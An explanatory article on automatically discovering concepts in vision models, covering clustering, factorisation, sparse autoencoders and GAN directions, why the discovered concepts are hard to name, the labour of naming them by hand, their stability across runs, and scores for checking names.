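# Interpreting automatically discovered concepts in vision models with less human labour

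## Why a discovered concept comes without a name

A vision model is a neural network that takes an image as input and outputs, for instance, a class such as "zebra" or "fire engine". Its early layers represent visual properties such as edges and curves, and its later layers represent properties such as floppy ears and wheels. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, call these properties concepts. Their algorithms can extract thousands of concepts from a network without anyone specifying what to look for. These algorithms return numbers or groups of images, so somebody has to work out afterwards that concept 412, say, is "stripes".

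The names let people check what a model relies on. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) examined Inception-V3, a widely used image classifier, and found that its most important concept for the class "basketball" was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. Of the 50 training images they checked for that class, 48 contained a jersey. Someone had to recognise the image fragments as jerseys before anyone could see this bias. A classifier with such a bias may fail on a ball lying in a driveway, and testing it on more photographs of matches would not expose the problem.

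### From an image to a direction

The network receives a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) uses images of 224 by 224 pixels throughout, so each image is 150,528 numbers. The network passes these numbers through a series of layers. In a simple layer, each unit, or neuron, multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by learned weights and adds up the results; many networks then replace a negative sum with zero. The list of numbers that a layer produces for one image is a vector called the activation. Many recent models first cut the image into square patches and compute a vector for each patch, and the average of these vectors can represent the whole image.

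A concept can be spread across several neurons. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that the basic units of a network are directions, which they define as linear combinations of the neurons in a layer. They presented this claim as speculative and acknowledged that researchers disagree about how far networks contain meaningful units.

Suppose that a layer has only three neurons and that the direction for stripes is (0.8, 0.6, 0). A photograph of a zebra gives the activation (2, 1, 0). To find how strongly the concept is present, multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the products, an operation called the dot product:

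0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2.2

A photograph of a lawn gives (0, 1, 3), and its dot product with the same direction is only 0.6. The large third number makes no difference because the direction gives that neuron no weight. Adding the direction to the lawn's activation produces (0.8, 1.6, 3) and raises the dot product from 0.6 to 1.6, so moving along a direction strengthens its concept. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons, but the arithmetic is the same. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar call the dot product the concept score in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022).

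The word "stripes" entered this example as a premise. Nobody could recover it from the numbers 0.8, 0.6 and 0.

### Choosing a concept first, or discovering one

In one family of methods, a person names the concept first. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). An analyst who wants to know whether stripes matter to the class "zebra" collects photographs of striped things, about 30 in some of their experiments, and a set of random photographs. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the network's activations for the two sets. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the direction for stripes. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which moving the activations slightly in this direction would raise the network's score for "zebra".

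Even a set of images with nothing in common will yield a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with new random photographs each time, and accept a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. *FastCAV* (2025) treats poor separation between the two sets of images as a sign that the network has not sufficiently learned the concept.

The analyst never has to guess what the direction means, because the example images fixed its intended meaning in advance. But somebody must first think of the concept and find the examples. Ghorbani and colleagues object that the possible concepts are unlimited and that people may pick the wrong ones. For example, an analyst studying basketball would collect pictures of balls and hoops long before pictures of jerseys.

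Discovery reverses the order of work. Some algorithms group similar image fragments, as Ghorbani and colleagues did, and others search the activations for directions. A common tool of the second kind is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Each feature is a direction with a rule for how strongly it is active on an image. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, write the quantity that SAE training minimises as

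L(x) = R(x) + λS(x)

where R measures how badly the features rebuild the activation x, S penalises the use of many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. Neither term refers to words or to the categories that people use. Chiaburu and colleagues accordingly point out that an SAE can meet the usual mathematical conditions with no theoretical guarantee that its features match human concepts.

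Automatic discovery moves the human work from collecting examples to interpreting results. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023), a survey, notes that people must inspect automatically extracted concepts by hand because these concepts have no labels. They usually look at the highly activating images, those in a dataset on which the feature is most active, and ask what the images have in common.

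In *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024) extracted 3,000 unnamed concepts from a classifier for ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes, and built a second classifier that uses those concepts to classify images. To save labour, they named only the concepts for a case study of ten classes. Their notes on one photograph, an electric ray that the model misclassified as a stingray, include "blue dotted ray skin", "sand ground" and, for concept 22, a question mark. They gave the photograph, the names and the model's weights to GPT-4o, a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and answers in text. Without the names, GPT-4o would have had little to reason about. With them, it proposed changes to the weights to correct the mistake, though many were too strong and the researchers had to scale them down.

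### Why the meaning is hard to supply

One obstacle to naming a feature is that it may be polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things. For example, the images that most strongly activate a feature might show teapots and tree bark. The name "teapot" would be wrong for the bark images, and "teapots and bark" may leave out a third subject found in images that activate the feature less strongly. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in the classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To rule out a subtle property common to all three, they generated images that activate the neuron as strongly as possible. These images contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a shared property.

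A leading explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied in small artificial networks. A layer with 1,000 neurons can have only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another. If the network represents more concepts than that, some directions must overlap, and measuring one concept also picks up traces of others. This works well when each concept is rare. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest possible case, in which two concepts share one number. The first concept adds 1 and the second subtracts 1, so a positive value indicates the first and a negative value the second. The method fails only when both are present, because they cancel to zero and the image appears to contain neither. If each concept occurs independently in 5% of images, that happens in one image in 400.

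Polysemanticity does not prove superposition, however. Shi and colleagues also consider two concepts whose directions are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the two neurons that carry them. Both neurons respond to both concepts, but measuring activity along the concepts' own directions separates them perfectly. The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* recalls early evidence of the underlying problem from a 2013 study of vision models by Szegedy and colleagues, in which single neurons seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons.

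Even a feature with one meaning can be hard to interpret, because the images that activate it most strongly share several properties. Suppose the top ten all show red fire engines parked in a street. The feature could stand for red, trucks, ladders or streets. Images of a red apple and a yellow fire engine would help to decide between these, but neither is among the ten. Yeh and colleagues describe a model that responds only to whether an animal is black or white, in a dataset where 90% of the cats are white and 90% of the dogs are black. The direction for "cat" may then lie close to the direction for the colour, and a TCAV test could wrongly connect the model's output with cats. Kim and colleagues found a mild form of this when they ranked pictures of stripes by a direction learned from images of chief executives. The top three were pinstripes, presumably because of the suits and ties in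 those images.

A VLM shown the same pictures has the same problem because, as *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) observes, it bases its explanation on correlated visual evidence. People are also quick to find patterns. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on a text model, in which annotators read sets of sentences that scored highest on a given direction. The annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for the model's own coordinates and 82% of the sets for random directions, compared with 14% for sentences drawn at random. The experiment involved no images, but it gives good reason to distrust a name supported only by the similarity of the top examples.

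Sometimes the images show a concept clearly, but English has no ordinary noun for it. For example, a feature might be active wherever two objects almost touch and a thin strip of background shows between them. The high-low frequency detectors that Olah and colleagues found in InceptionV1 are a real example. These neurons respond to fine detail on one side of a small region and smooth texture on the other, which seems to help the network find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. The researchers had not expected such a feature and at first found it confusing.

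Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should coin new words for machine concepts. Their argument is mainly about language models, but their best-known example is move 37 in the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 Go match against Lee Sedol, which surprised expert players and may have rested on a pattern that no human had thought of. Hewitt and colleagues accept that it may always be possible to describe such a concept in familiar words, but they expect the description to be cumbersome. They also warn that familiar words can lead people to assume familiar meanings. For example, people may think a neuron labelled "sentiment" represents the human notion of sentiment when it only overlaps with it. A short phrase is probably enough for most visual features, so the warning about familiar words is the more useful part of the argument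 for vision models.

The last difficulty is that one human concept may be split over several features. Suppose one feature is active on wheels seen from the side and another on wheels half hidden by a mudguard. "Wheel" is true of every image that activates the first feature, but it is also true of many images that don't. It is therefore not a faithful name for that feature, because a faithful name must apply to the images on which the concept is active and not to the others. Klotz and colleagues give a different kind of example, "striped belly", which might be split into one feature for the stripe pattern and one for the belly region, so that neither alone matches the phrase. A concept can also be split spatially. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) reports that standard SAEs learn features that cover scattered pieces of the image where a person would mark out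 one region.

Shi and colleagues explain that a set with too few features tends to merge concepts that often occur together. A larger set can split one concept among several narrower features, so changing the number of features does not solve both problems.

### How long it takes to name everything by hand

If one person spends two minutes on each feature, opening the highly activating images, deciding what they share and typing a name, an SAE with 8,192 features would take about 273 hours to label, or nearly seven 40-hour weeks. At 30 seconds per feature, the job would take about 68 hours. At ten minutes, which a difficult feature could easily need, it would take about 1,365 hours.

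That work produces one unchecked name per feature, for one layer of one model. Having a second person name the same features independently would double the work, and a newly trained SAE would need new names. At the same two minutes per name, the 3,000 ImageNet concepts of Schrodi and colleagues would have taken 100 hours to name. They list manual naming as the main limitation of their method because it does not scale to large numbers of concepts.

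Other models can do much of the image inspection. CLIP maps images and text into one vector space, so a program can measure how similar an image is to a word. Given a list of candidate words, the program can automatically rank them by similarity to the images that strongly activate a feature. A VLM can describe the images directly, without such a list.

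## Discovering the concepts: clusters of image regions and directions in activation space

A person names a concept by examining what the discovery algorithm returns. They can look directly at a group of image fragments, but somebody first has to collect images that show what a direction in activation space represents.

### ACE: clustering pieces of images

Ghorbani and colleagues found the basketball jerseys with a method they named Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE). It handles one class at a time. For the class "police van", it works like this:

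1. Take 50 training images of police vans and cut up each of them three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. The segmentation algorithm groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour. Large segments tend to show whole objects, and small ones show parts and textures. This gives 50 × (15 + 50 + 80) = 7,250 segments.
2. Resize each segment to the size that the network accepts, fill the empty area around it with grey, and record the activation in one of the network's later layers.
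3. Sort the segments into 25 clusters with k-means. This algorithm places 25 centres in activation space, assigns every segment to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its segments, and repeats the last two operations until little changes.
4. Discard outliers. Keep only the 40 segments closest to each centre, and drop clusters that are very small or whose segments come from only a few images. Asphalt appears in almost every picture of a police van and survives, while a patch of grass from a single picture does not.
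5. Compute a TCAV score for each remaining cluster, using its segments as the example images, and rank the clusters by that score.

For each class, the person naming the concepts gets at most 25 groups, ranked by importance, each with up to 40 image fragments. When Ghorbani and colleagues removed the five most important concepts from a set of validation images, the network misclassified more than 80% of the images it had previously classified correctly. Someone short of time could save a lot of work by naming only those five.

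People found ACE's clusters coherent but often disagreed about what to call them. In one test, 30 participants looked for the odd one out among six images. They were right 99% of the time with ACE's clusters and 97% of the time with concepts from a dataset labelled by people. In another test, participants distinguished a real cluster from a random set of segments in 95.6% of cases. They also described the cluster in one word, and on average 56% of them chose the most frequent word or a synonym of it. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head".

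ACE sometimes returns what looks like the same concept more than once. For one class it produced three clusters of sea surface (wavy, calm and shiny), all with similarly high scores. Ghorbani and colleagues left open whether the network represents these surfaces differently or whether ACE should have merged them. The grey filling is another weakness, because it makes the activation depend partly on the grey and on the shape of the cut-out.

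### Better segments: SegDiscover and HU-MCD

ACE needs images of a known class. *SegDiscover* (Huang, Chen and Rudin, 2022) drops this requirement and searches whole datasets of street and everyday scenes without labels. It cuts each image into medium-sized segments and merges tiny or oddly shaped ones with a neighbour of similar hue. A network trained on unlabelled images then computes an activation for each segment. Plain k-means works poorly when some concepts take up much more of the activation space than others, so SegDiscover first makes many small clusters, 200 in the main experiment, and then combines them into 27. Finally, it trains another network to predict each pixel's cluster from the whole image. This corrects errors from processing segments in isolation, such as a piece of wall placed in the "sky" cluster.

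SegDiscover outputs a map in which every pixel belongs to exactly one concept. Huang and colleagues compared these maps with 27 human-annotated categories in COCO-Stuff, a dataset of everyday scenes. Their main score is the area shared by a predicted region and an annotated region, divided by the area the two cover together, and averaged over the categories. SegDiscover scored 14.3%, and the best earlier method scored 11.8%. Both scores are low, but a mismatch with the annotations is not always a mistake. For example, SegDiscover made separate clusters for faces and for skiers, where the dataset has only "person".

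*Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) keeps ACE's basic idea but replaces most of its parts. Its method, HU-MCD, segments images with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a network trained on masks that people annotated to mark which pixels belong to a given part or object. SAM's masks follow the outlines of wheels, heads and hands much more closely than patches of similar colour do. HU-MCD uses 400 training images per class, takes SAM's finest set of masks for each image, and ignores masks that cover less than 1% of the image. It sets the number of clusters to the average number of segments per image instead of a fixed 25.

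To avoid the grey filling, HU-MCD passes the mask through the network along with the image. At each layer it discards values that depend only on hidden pixels, so the calculation resembles running the network on an irregularly shaped picture. The exception is the first layer, which processes the whole image before Grobrügge and colleagues apply the mask. Masking earlier would involve padding around the segment's edge, which could wipe out the shape of a small object such as a car tyre. Masking after the first layer lets in a narrow band of context around the segment. When a mask covers more than a quarter of the image, they shrink it slightly, because a large background segment could otherwise reveal the outline of the object missing from it.

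HU-MCD then represents each cluster by a subspace, which contains all the points that can be reached by combining a few directions. It finds these directions with principal component analysis (PCA), which looks for those along which a set of points varies most. A single concept may need several directions. For instance, wheels seen from the side and wheels half hidden by a mudguard could produce rather different activations, and a subspace can include both.

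The subspaces also let researchers calculate how much of a classification the discovered concepts account for, which is called completeness. HU-MCD splits the network's final activation into one part per concept and a remainder that no concept covers. Only a linear layer follows, so the contributions of all the parts add up exactly to the network's score for the class. If the score for "zebra" is 10, and stripes contribute 6 and grass contributes 1, someone who has named both concepts knows that 3 points are still unexplained. ACE provides no such figure. For earlier layers, the sum is no longer exact and researchers would have to approximate it.

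Grobrügge and colleagues tested the results on 41 people recruited online. Each question showed an image with one region highlighted, and participants chose which of five concepts from the same class matched the region. They also marked which concepts they recognised and described those in one or two words. The comparison included ACE and an earlier method, MCD, which clusters the cells of a coarse grid instead of segments.

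| | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 70.2% | 42.9% | 31.2% |
| Concepts that participants recognised | 67.1% | 45.7% | 50.3% |
| Concepts that participants recognised and described differently from the others | 61.0% | 37.8% | 38.4% |

Random choice would give about 20% correct matches. The researchers excluded participants who scored below that level, which probably raised all three figures a little. ACE's 43% is much lower than the 99% in the odd-one-out test, but the tasks were different. Choosing between five concepts of one class is hard if several are near duplicates, such as wavy, calm and shiny sea. MCD's concepts may also include near duplicates, since people recognised half of them but gave many of them the same description (bottom row of the table).

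Grobrügge and colleagues also tested how well each method ranked concepts by importance. For 500 validation images, they hid concepts one by one, starting with the most important, and recorded how quickly the network's accuracy fell. They then did the reverse, starting with a fully hidden image and revealing concepts one by one. They plotted accuracy against the fraction of hidden pixels. HU-MCD outperformed ACE and MCD when concepts were hidden. In the harder test, where concepts were revealed, ACE performed almost at random, while HU-MCD was at least as good as MCD.

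Grobrügge and colleagues attribute the clearer concepts to SAM's training on human annotations. That training could also limit which concepts are found, because SAM proposes regions that people would mark out. A network may use properties that do not fill such a region, like the thin strip of background between two objects that almost touch, and a method that only clusters SAM's segments is unlikely to find such properties.

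### Matrix factorisation and CRAFT

Clustering puts each segment into exactly one group, which is awkward for a picture of a zebra standing in grass. Matrix factorisation instead estimates how much of each concept an image contains. The activations of many images form a matrix A, with one row per image and one column per neuron. The method looks for two smaller matrices whose product comes close to A:

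A ≈ UW

Each row of W is the direction of one concept, and each row of U gives the amount of each concept in one image. Here is an example with three image crops, three neurons and two concepts. The first two activations are the zebra and lawn activations from the previous section.

| Image crop | Activation (row of A) | Amount of concept 1 | Amount of concept 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | (2, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
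| Lawn | (0, 1, 3) | 0 | 1 |
| Zebra in grass | (2, 2, 3) | 1 | 1 |

The directions in W are (2, 1, 0) for concept 1 and (0, 1, 3) for concept 2. Adding them gives (2, 2, 3), the activation of the zebra in grass. The algorithm had no labels for stripes or grass, but a person can easily guess both names from the amounts.

This is a non-negative factorisation, because neither U nor W contains a negative number. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits the same matrix into directions at right angles, chosen so that the first few rebuild as much of the matrix as possible. Here it returns roughly (0.41, 0.47, 0.79) and (0.81, 0.22, −0.55). These two directions also rebuild the matrix exactly, but they are much harder to name. The first is active on all three crops. The second is positive for the zebra and negative for the lawn, so the lawn becomes 2.8 times the first direction minus 1.4 times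 the second. PCA subtracts the average activation and then does the same calculation, so it has a similar problem.

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that k-means, PCA, non-negative factorisation and SAEs all minimise the difference between A and UW. They only place different restrictions on the two matrices:

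- In k-means, each row of U contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros, so each image has one concept.
- In PCA, the concept directions are at right angles to one another.
- In non-negative factorisation, no entry is below zero.
- In an SAE, a neural network computes U, and only a few entries in each row differ from zero.

On ResNet50, a common image classifier, Fel and colleagues measured a relative reconstruction error of 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for non-negative factorisation and 0.66 for k-means. Ruling out negative numbers therefore reduces accuracy only slightly. They also point out that PCA is based on variation and can therefore miss a concept present in every image. If all the pictures of a dog breed show the head, PCA may not identify the head as important.

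In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) build a full discovery method on the non-negative version. They collect the images that a network assigns to a class, rightly or wrongly, and cut them into rectangular crops, which need no grey filling. They compute the activation of each crop, factorise the matrix, and show people the crops with the largest amount of each concept. For "chain saw", these crops seem to show the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. They also compute a heat map for each concept, showing where it appears in a photograph.

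In one example, a network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". An ordinary heat map marks the important pixels but does not show what they have in common. CRAFT attributed the error mainly to two concepts, which the researchers interpreted as dirt and ski trousers. Dirt often appears in pictures of shovels, and people often wear ski trousers to clear snow. The researchers had to name the concepts themselves because CRAFT supplied only image crops and regions.

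CRAFT can also split a concept that people can't interpret into narrower ones. It takes the 10% of crops with the largest amount of the concept and factorises their activations in an earlier layer, where the network has merged fewer properties. Fel and colleagues tested this by asking 36 machine learning experts and 37 other people to find the odd one out among five crops. With the narrower concepts, accuracy rose from 70.2% to 74.8% for the experts, which could be chance, and from 61.1% to 67.0% for the others. Asked whether a crop fitted better with the original concept or the narrower one, about three quarters of participants chose the narrower one.

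CRAFT ranks the concepts by randomly reducing their amounts and measuring how much of the resulting variation in the network's output each concept causes. This ranking predicted the effect of removing concepts better than TCAV scores did.

Fel and colleagues also tested whether the concepts help people predict a classifier's answers on new images. For a classifier of huskies and wolves, participants reached 95.5% accuracy in the last session with CRAFT, 72.7% with ACE and 62.9% with no explanation. But for two similar species of fox, participants reached 49.4% with CRAFT and 58.8% with no explanation. Coherent concepts are evidently not much help if they leave out the fine differences between the classes.

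### Sparse autoencoders

ACE and CRAFT produce a few dozen concepts for each class. SAEs have largely replaced them where researchers want one large set of concepts for a whole layer, because SAEs can be trained on small batches of images like any other neural network. An SAE has two parts. The encoder computes how active each feature is for an activation x:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

E is a matrix of learned weights, b is a list of learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation:

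x̂ = Dz + c

Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and c is another list of constants. In the original version, the two-part training loss from the previous section becomes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

where m is the number of features. The penalty for using many features is simply the sum of their values, which has the side effect of making the values of the active features too small.

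A TopK SAE avoids this penalty by keeping only the K largest values in z and setting the others to zero. If the encoder computes 1.0 for stripes, 0.9 for grass, 0.2 for fence and 0.1 for sky, and K = 2, only stripes and grass remain. A variant, BatchTopK, applies the limit to a whole batch of images, so a crowded scene can use more features than a picture of an empty sky.

Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues proposed in 2025, take their name from nested Russian dolls. They put the features in an order and add up several reconstruction errors:

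‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + ‖x − x̂₃‖²

Here x̂₁ might use only the first 1,000 features, x̂₂ the first 4,000, and x̂₃ all 12,000. The first 1,000 must reconstruct the activation reasonably well on their own, so they tend to represent broad concepts such as "dog", while later features represent details such as the shape of an ear. An SAE can combine this Matryoshka design, which gives earlier features priority, with TopK, which limits how many features can be active at once.

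*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with factorisation, using 2,000 concepts from DINOv2, a vision model trained on unlabelled images. A TopK SAE accounted for 89.5% of the variation in the activations, while semi-NMF, a variant of non-negative factorisation that can handle negative activations, accounted for 67.4%. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared SAEs with k-means, PCA and semi-NMF on the newer DINOv3 and found that SAEs matched annotated categories better on almost all measures.

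Researchers who train an SAE on image patches can mark the patches where a feature is active in each highly activating image. These marks can completely change the name people give the feature. Among 16,000 concepts from DINOv2, Fel and colleagues found one that is active on the shadows of dogs. Without the marks, most people would probably call it "dog". Another concept is active on barbers but not on their customers, and a third is active on the edges of petals.

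An SAE has separate weights for measuring a feature (in the encoder) and for rebuilding the activation (in the decoder). Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, argue that any concept needs two directions, one for measuring it and one for writing it into the activation. For example, in a layer with two neurons, stripes might add (1, 0) to the activation and bright light might add (1, 1). The direction (1, −1) measures stripes without being affected by the light, because its dot product is 1 with (1, 0) and 0 with (1, 1). But adding stripes requires moving the activation along (1, 0). The measuring direction therefore selects the images that a person looks at, and the writing direction is the right one for testing what the concept does to the output.

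Doumanoglou and colleagues find the measuring directions by clustering activations instead of rebuilding them, and then estimate the matching writing directions. Their method doesn't name the concepts either, so they add names afterwards with Network Dissection, which compares the regions where a concept is active with regions that people have annotated.

### Directions in image generators

One can also generate an image and change it, instead of collecting photographs in which a concept is strong. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the generator turns a list of random numbers, called the latent code, into an image. Moving the code in a certain direction may turn a head or change the colour of a car. GANs were the leading image generators when the methods below appeared. Diffusion models have since replaced them for most purposes, but GANs are still convenient here because a small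 step in the latent code usually changes the image slightly and smoothly.

*GANSpace* (2020) samples many latent codes, records the activations they produce in the early layers of a generator, and uses PCA to find the directions in which these activations vary most. The leading directions often control a visible attribute, but they can change several attributes at once. In StyleGAN2, which receives the code separately at each layer, editing only some layers can reduce this problem. For example, applying the second direction to only the first three layers turns the head with less effect on the person's identity and gender expression. In *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023) still found many edits that mixed attributes. They got cleaner edits when they replaced PCA with independent component analysis, which looks for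 directions along which the activations vary independently.

Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, needed no sampled images. Their method, SeFa, uses only the weights of the generator. The first operation on a latent code z has the form

y = Az + b

Moving z a distance α in the direction n changes y by αAn, whatever the original image was. SeFa therefore looks for directions of length 1 that make An as long as possible. These are the eigenvectors of AᵀA with the largest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a vector that a matrix stretches or shrinks without moving it off its line. Suppose the latent code has two numbers, and A multiplies the first by 3 and leaves the second unchanged. A step of length 1 along the first number changes y by 3, a step along the second changes it by 1, and a diagonal step changes it by about 2.2. SeFa would rank the first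 direction highest. The calculation takes less than a second for one generator.

A direction that changes y a lot may not change the picture in a meaningful way. Shen and Zhou had 10 annotators examine the top 50 directions for several generators. In the lowest layers of a car generator, the annotators found that 10 of the 50 directions had an obvious effect and 10 had a clear meaning. For street scenes, both counts were 9.

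Some meaningful changes are also too small for SeFa to find. In a face generator, its best direction for eyeglasses raised an eyeglasses detector's score by only 0.09, but raised the gender score by 0.55. A supervised method trained on labelled faces raised the eyeglasses score by 0.24, though it also changed the gender score by 0.37. Shen and Zhou explain that glasses alter only a small part of the image.

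These methods give the namer a row of pictures in which something gradually changes. This can be easier to interpret than ten unrelated photographs because most of the image stays the same. But the directions describe how the generator varies its pictures, and a classifier may ignore many of those variations unless researchers train the generator alongside it, as in StylEx.

### Stability and the naming work that remains

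If a second run on the same model returns different concepts, the names from the first run are of limited use. To measure stability, researchers pair each direction from one run with a direction from another, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity. They then average the cosine similarity of the pairs, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel and colleagues measured a stability of 0.54 for a TopK SAE on DINOv2 and 0.93 for semi-NMF. They took a score near 0.5 to mean, roughly, that about half the concepts come back and the rest are new. But the score is an average, so it could also be near 0.5 if every concept came back moderately altered. To make the SAE more stable, they required each feature's direction to be close to a weighted average of real activations. This raised stability to 0.93 and left reconstruction quality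 almost unchanged.

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, ran the broadest recent comparison. They trained each type of SAE three times for nine combinations of size and sparsity. The averages for the two vision models were:

| | CLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Matryoshka | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| ConSDL | 0.78 | 0.84 |

The scores for TopK are higher than in the study by Fel and colleagues, probably because of differences in size and training, so it is safer to compare methods within one study. ConSDL, the new method of Choi and colleagues, has no encoder. It searches separately for the best combination of features for every activation, which takes more computing time. It also penalises features that are active together and point in nearly the same direction. In a set of 12,288 features for CLIP, this penalty reduced the number of duplicates from 5,564 to one,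 so people have fewer redundant features to name.

In artificial data with known concepts, Choi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the stability of a set of directions and how well the set matched the true ones. Stability still does not guarantee that a feature corresponds to something real in the model.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) helps to explain the instability by showing mathematically that standard SAEs are likely to learn different features in different runs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the features that recur across runs carry most of the useful information. The others have little effect individually but together cover a similar subspace each time. Many of these unstable features respond to rare surface forms, which suggests that the study used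 text, so the result may not apply fully to images. *FaCT* (2025) varied the number of active features rather than the random starting point and measured stability of 0.76 and 0.70 in two layers of an image classifier.

In their 2023 comparison, Fel and colleagues repeated the extraction for the older methods on different subsets of the images. On ResNet50, k-means scored 0.08, non-negative factorisation 0.14 and PCA 0.38, where lower is better. SeFa has no random step, so it always gives the same directions for the same generator, but a retrained generator would need a new analysis.

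| Method | Number of concepts | Location in the image | Stability | What remains to be named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | Up to 25 per class | Segments | Probably high, judging by k-means | Groups of fragments, some of them duplicates |
| SegDiscover | 27 per dataset in the main tests | Every pixel | No figure | Groups of segments |
| HU-MCD | About as many per class as an image has segments | SAM masks | No figure | Groups of well-cut segments |
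| CRAFT | Usually 25 per class | Heat map for each concept | Fairly high | Crops with the largest amounts |
| TopK SAE | Thousands per layer | Patches | Moderate | Highly activating images for each feature |
| Matryoshka SAE | Thousands per layer, from broad to specific | Patches | Low | Highly activating images for each feature |
| GANSpace and SeFa | Typically tens of useful directions | Only by comparing edited images | SeFa repeats exactly for one generator | Rows of changing images |

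Counts per class can understate the total labelling work. Running ACE on all 1,000 ImageNet classes could produce up to 25,000 clusters, and concepts such as "grass" or "sky" would appear in many classes. An SAE produces one set of features for all the classes, but naming 12,288 features at two minutes each would still take about 410 hours.

One way to reduce this work is to train the SAE several times and name only the features that recur. For CLIP, Choi and colleagues found about 4,000 features with an average similarity above 0.7 in a standard SAE of that size. Naming them would take about 133 hours. ConSDL had about 9,000, which would take 300 hours, partly because it splits concepts more finely. The standard SAE had one feature for "beer bottle", while ConSDL had five, including bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. A person can probably name each of these more precisely than the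 single broad feature, but there are more names to write and the features differ less from one another.

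## Setting the test that a name must pass

A name can fit every image its author looked at and still be wrong about most of what the feature does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, give an example from ResNet50. The images that activate neuron 136 most strongly show snow and skiing, which suggests the name "skiing". At lower activations it responds to dog-like animals, which would be hard to guess from the top images.

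A neuron's lower activations also affect the network's output. Oikarinen and Weng set each neuron of ResNet50 to zero and measured how the network's accuracy and error changed on each of 50,000 images. On average, the 15 most strongly activating images accounted for only 0.26% of a neuron's total effect, and the top 10% of images accounted for 31%.

A name must therefore be tested on images that played no part in choosing it. It also helps to decide on the test before naming starts. Someone who already likes a name can easily find images that support it, or a score on which it does well.

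### Names that are too broad or too narrow

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use six pictures to show how a score can reward a bad name. The pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron is active on the first three. Recall is the fraction of the active images that the name describes. Precision is the fraction of the images described by the name on which the neuron is active. F1 combines them and is high only when both are high:

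F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Name | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Animal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Recall gives "animal" a perfect score although it is too broad. Precision gives "dog" and "cat" perfect scores although they are too narrow.

Many researchers check names by showing people the highly activating images and asking whether the name fits. This check measures only recall. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores by corrupting the labels of known concepts. They removed half the labels at random to imitate a name that is too narrow, and added false labels until there were twice as many to imitate one that is too broad. A sound score should fall in both cases, but recall never fell when they doubled the labels. Five scores passed both tests, including F1, correlation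 and intersection over union.

### The detection score

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, introduced the detection score for text. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, adapted it to images. A judge, usually a VLM, receives the name and a set of new images, and answers yes or no for each image. The researchers then compare the answers with the feature's activations. If TP is the number of active images that get a yes, FP the number of inactive images that get a yes, and FN the number of active images that get a no, then

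F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

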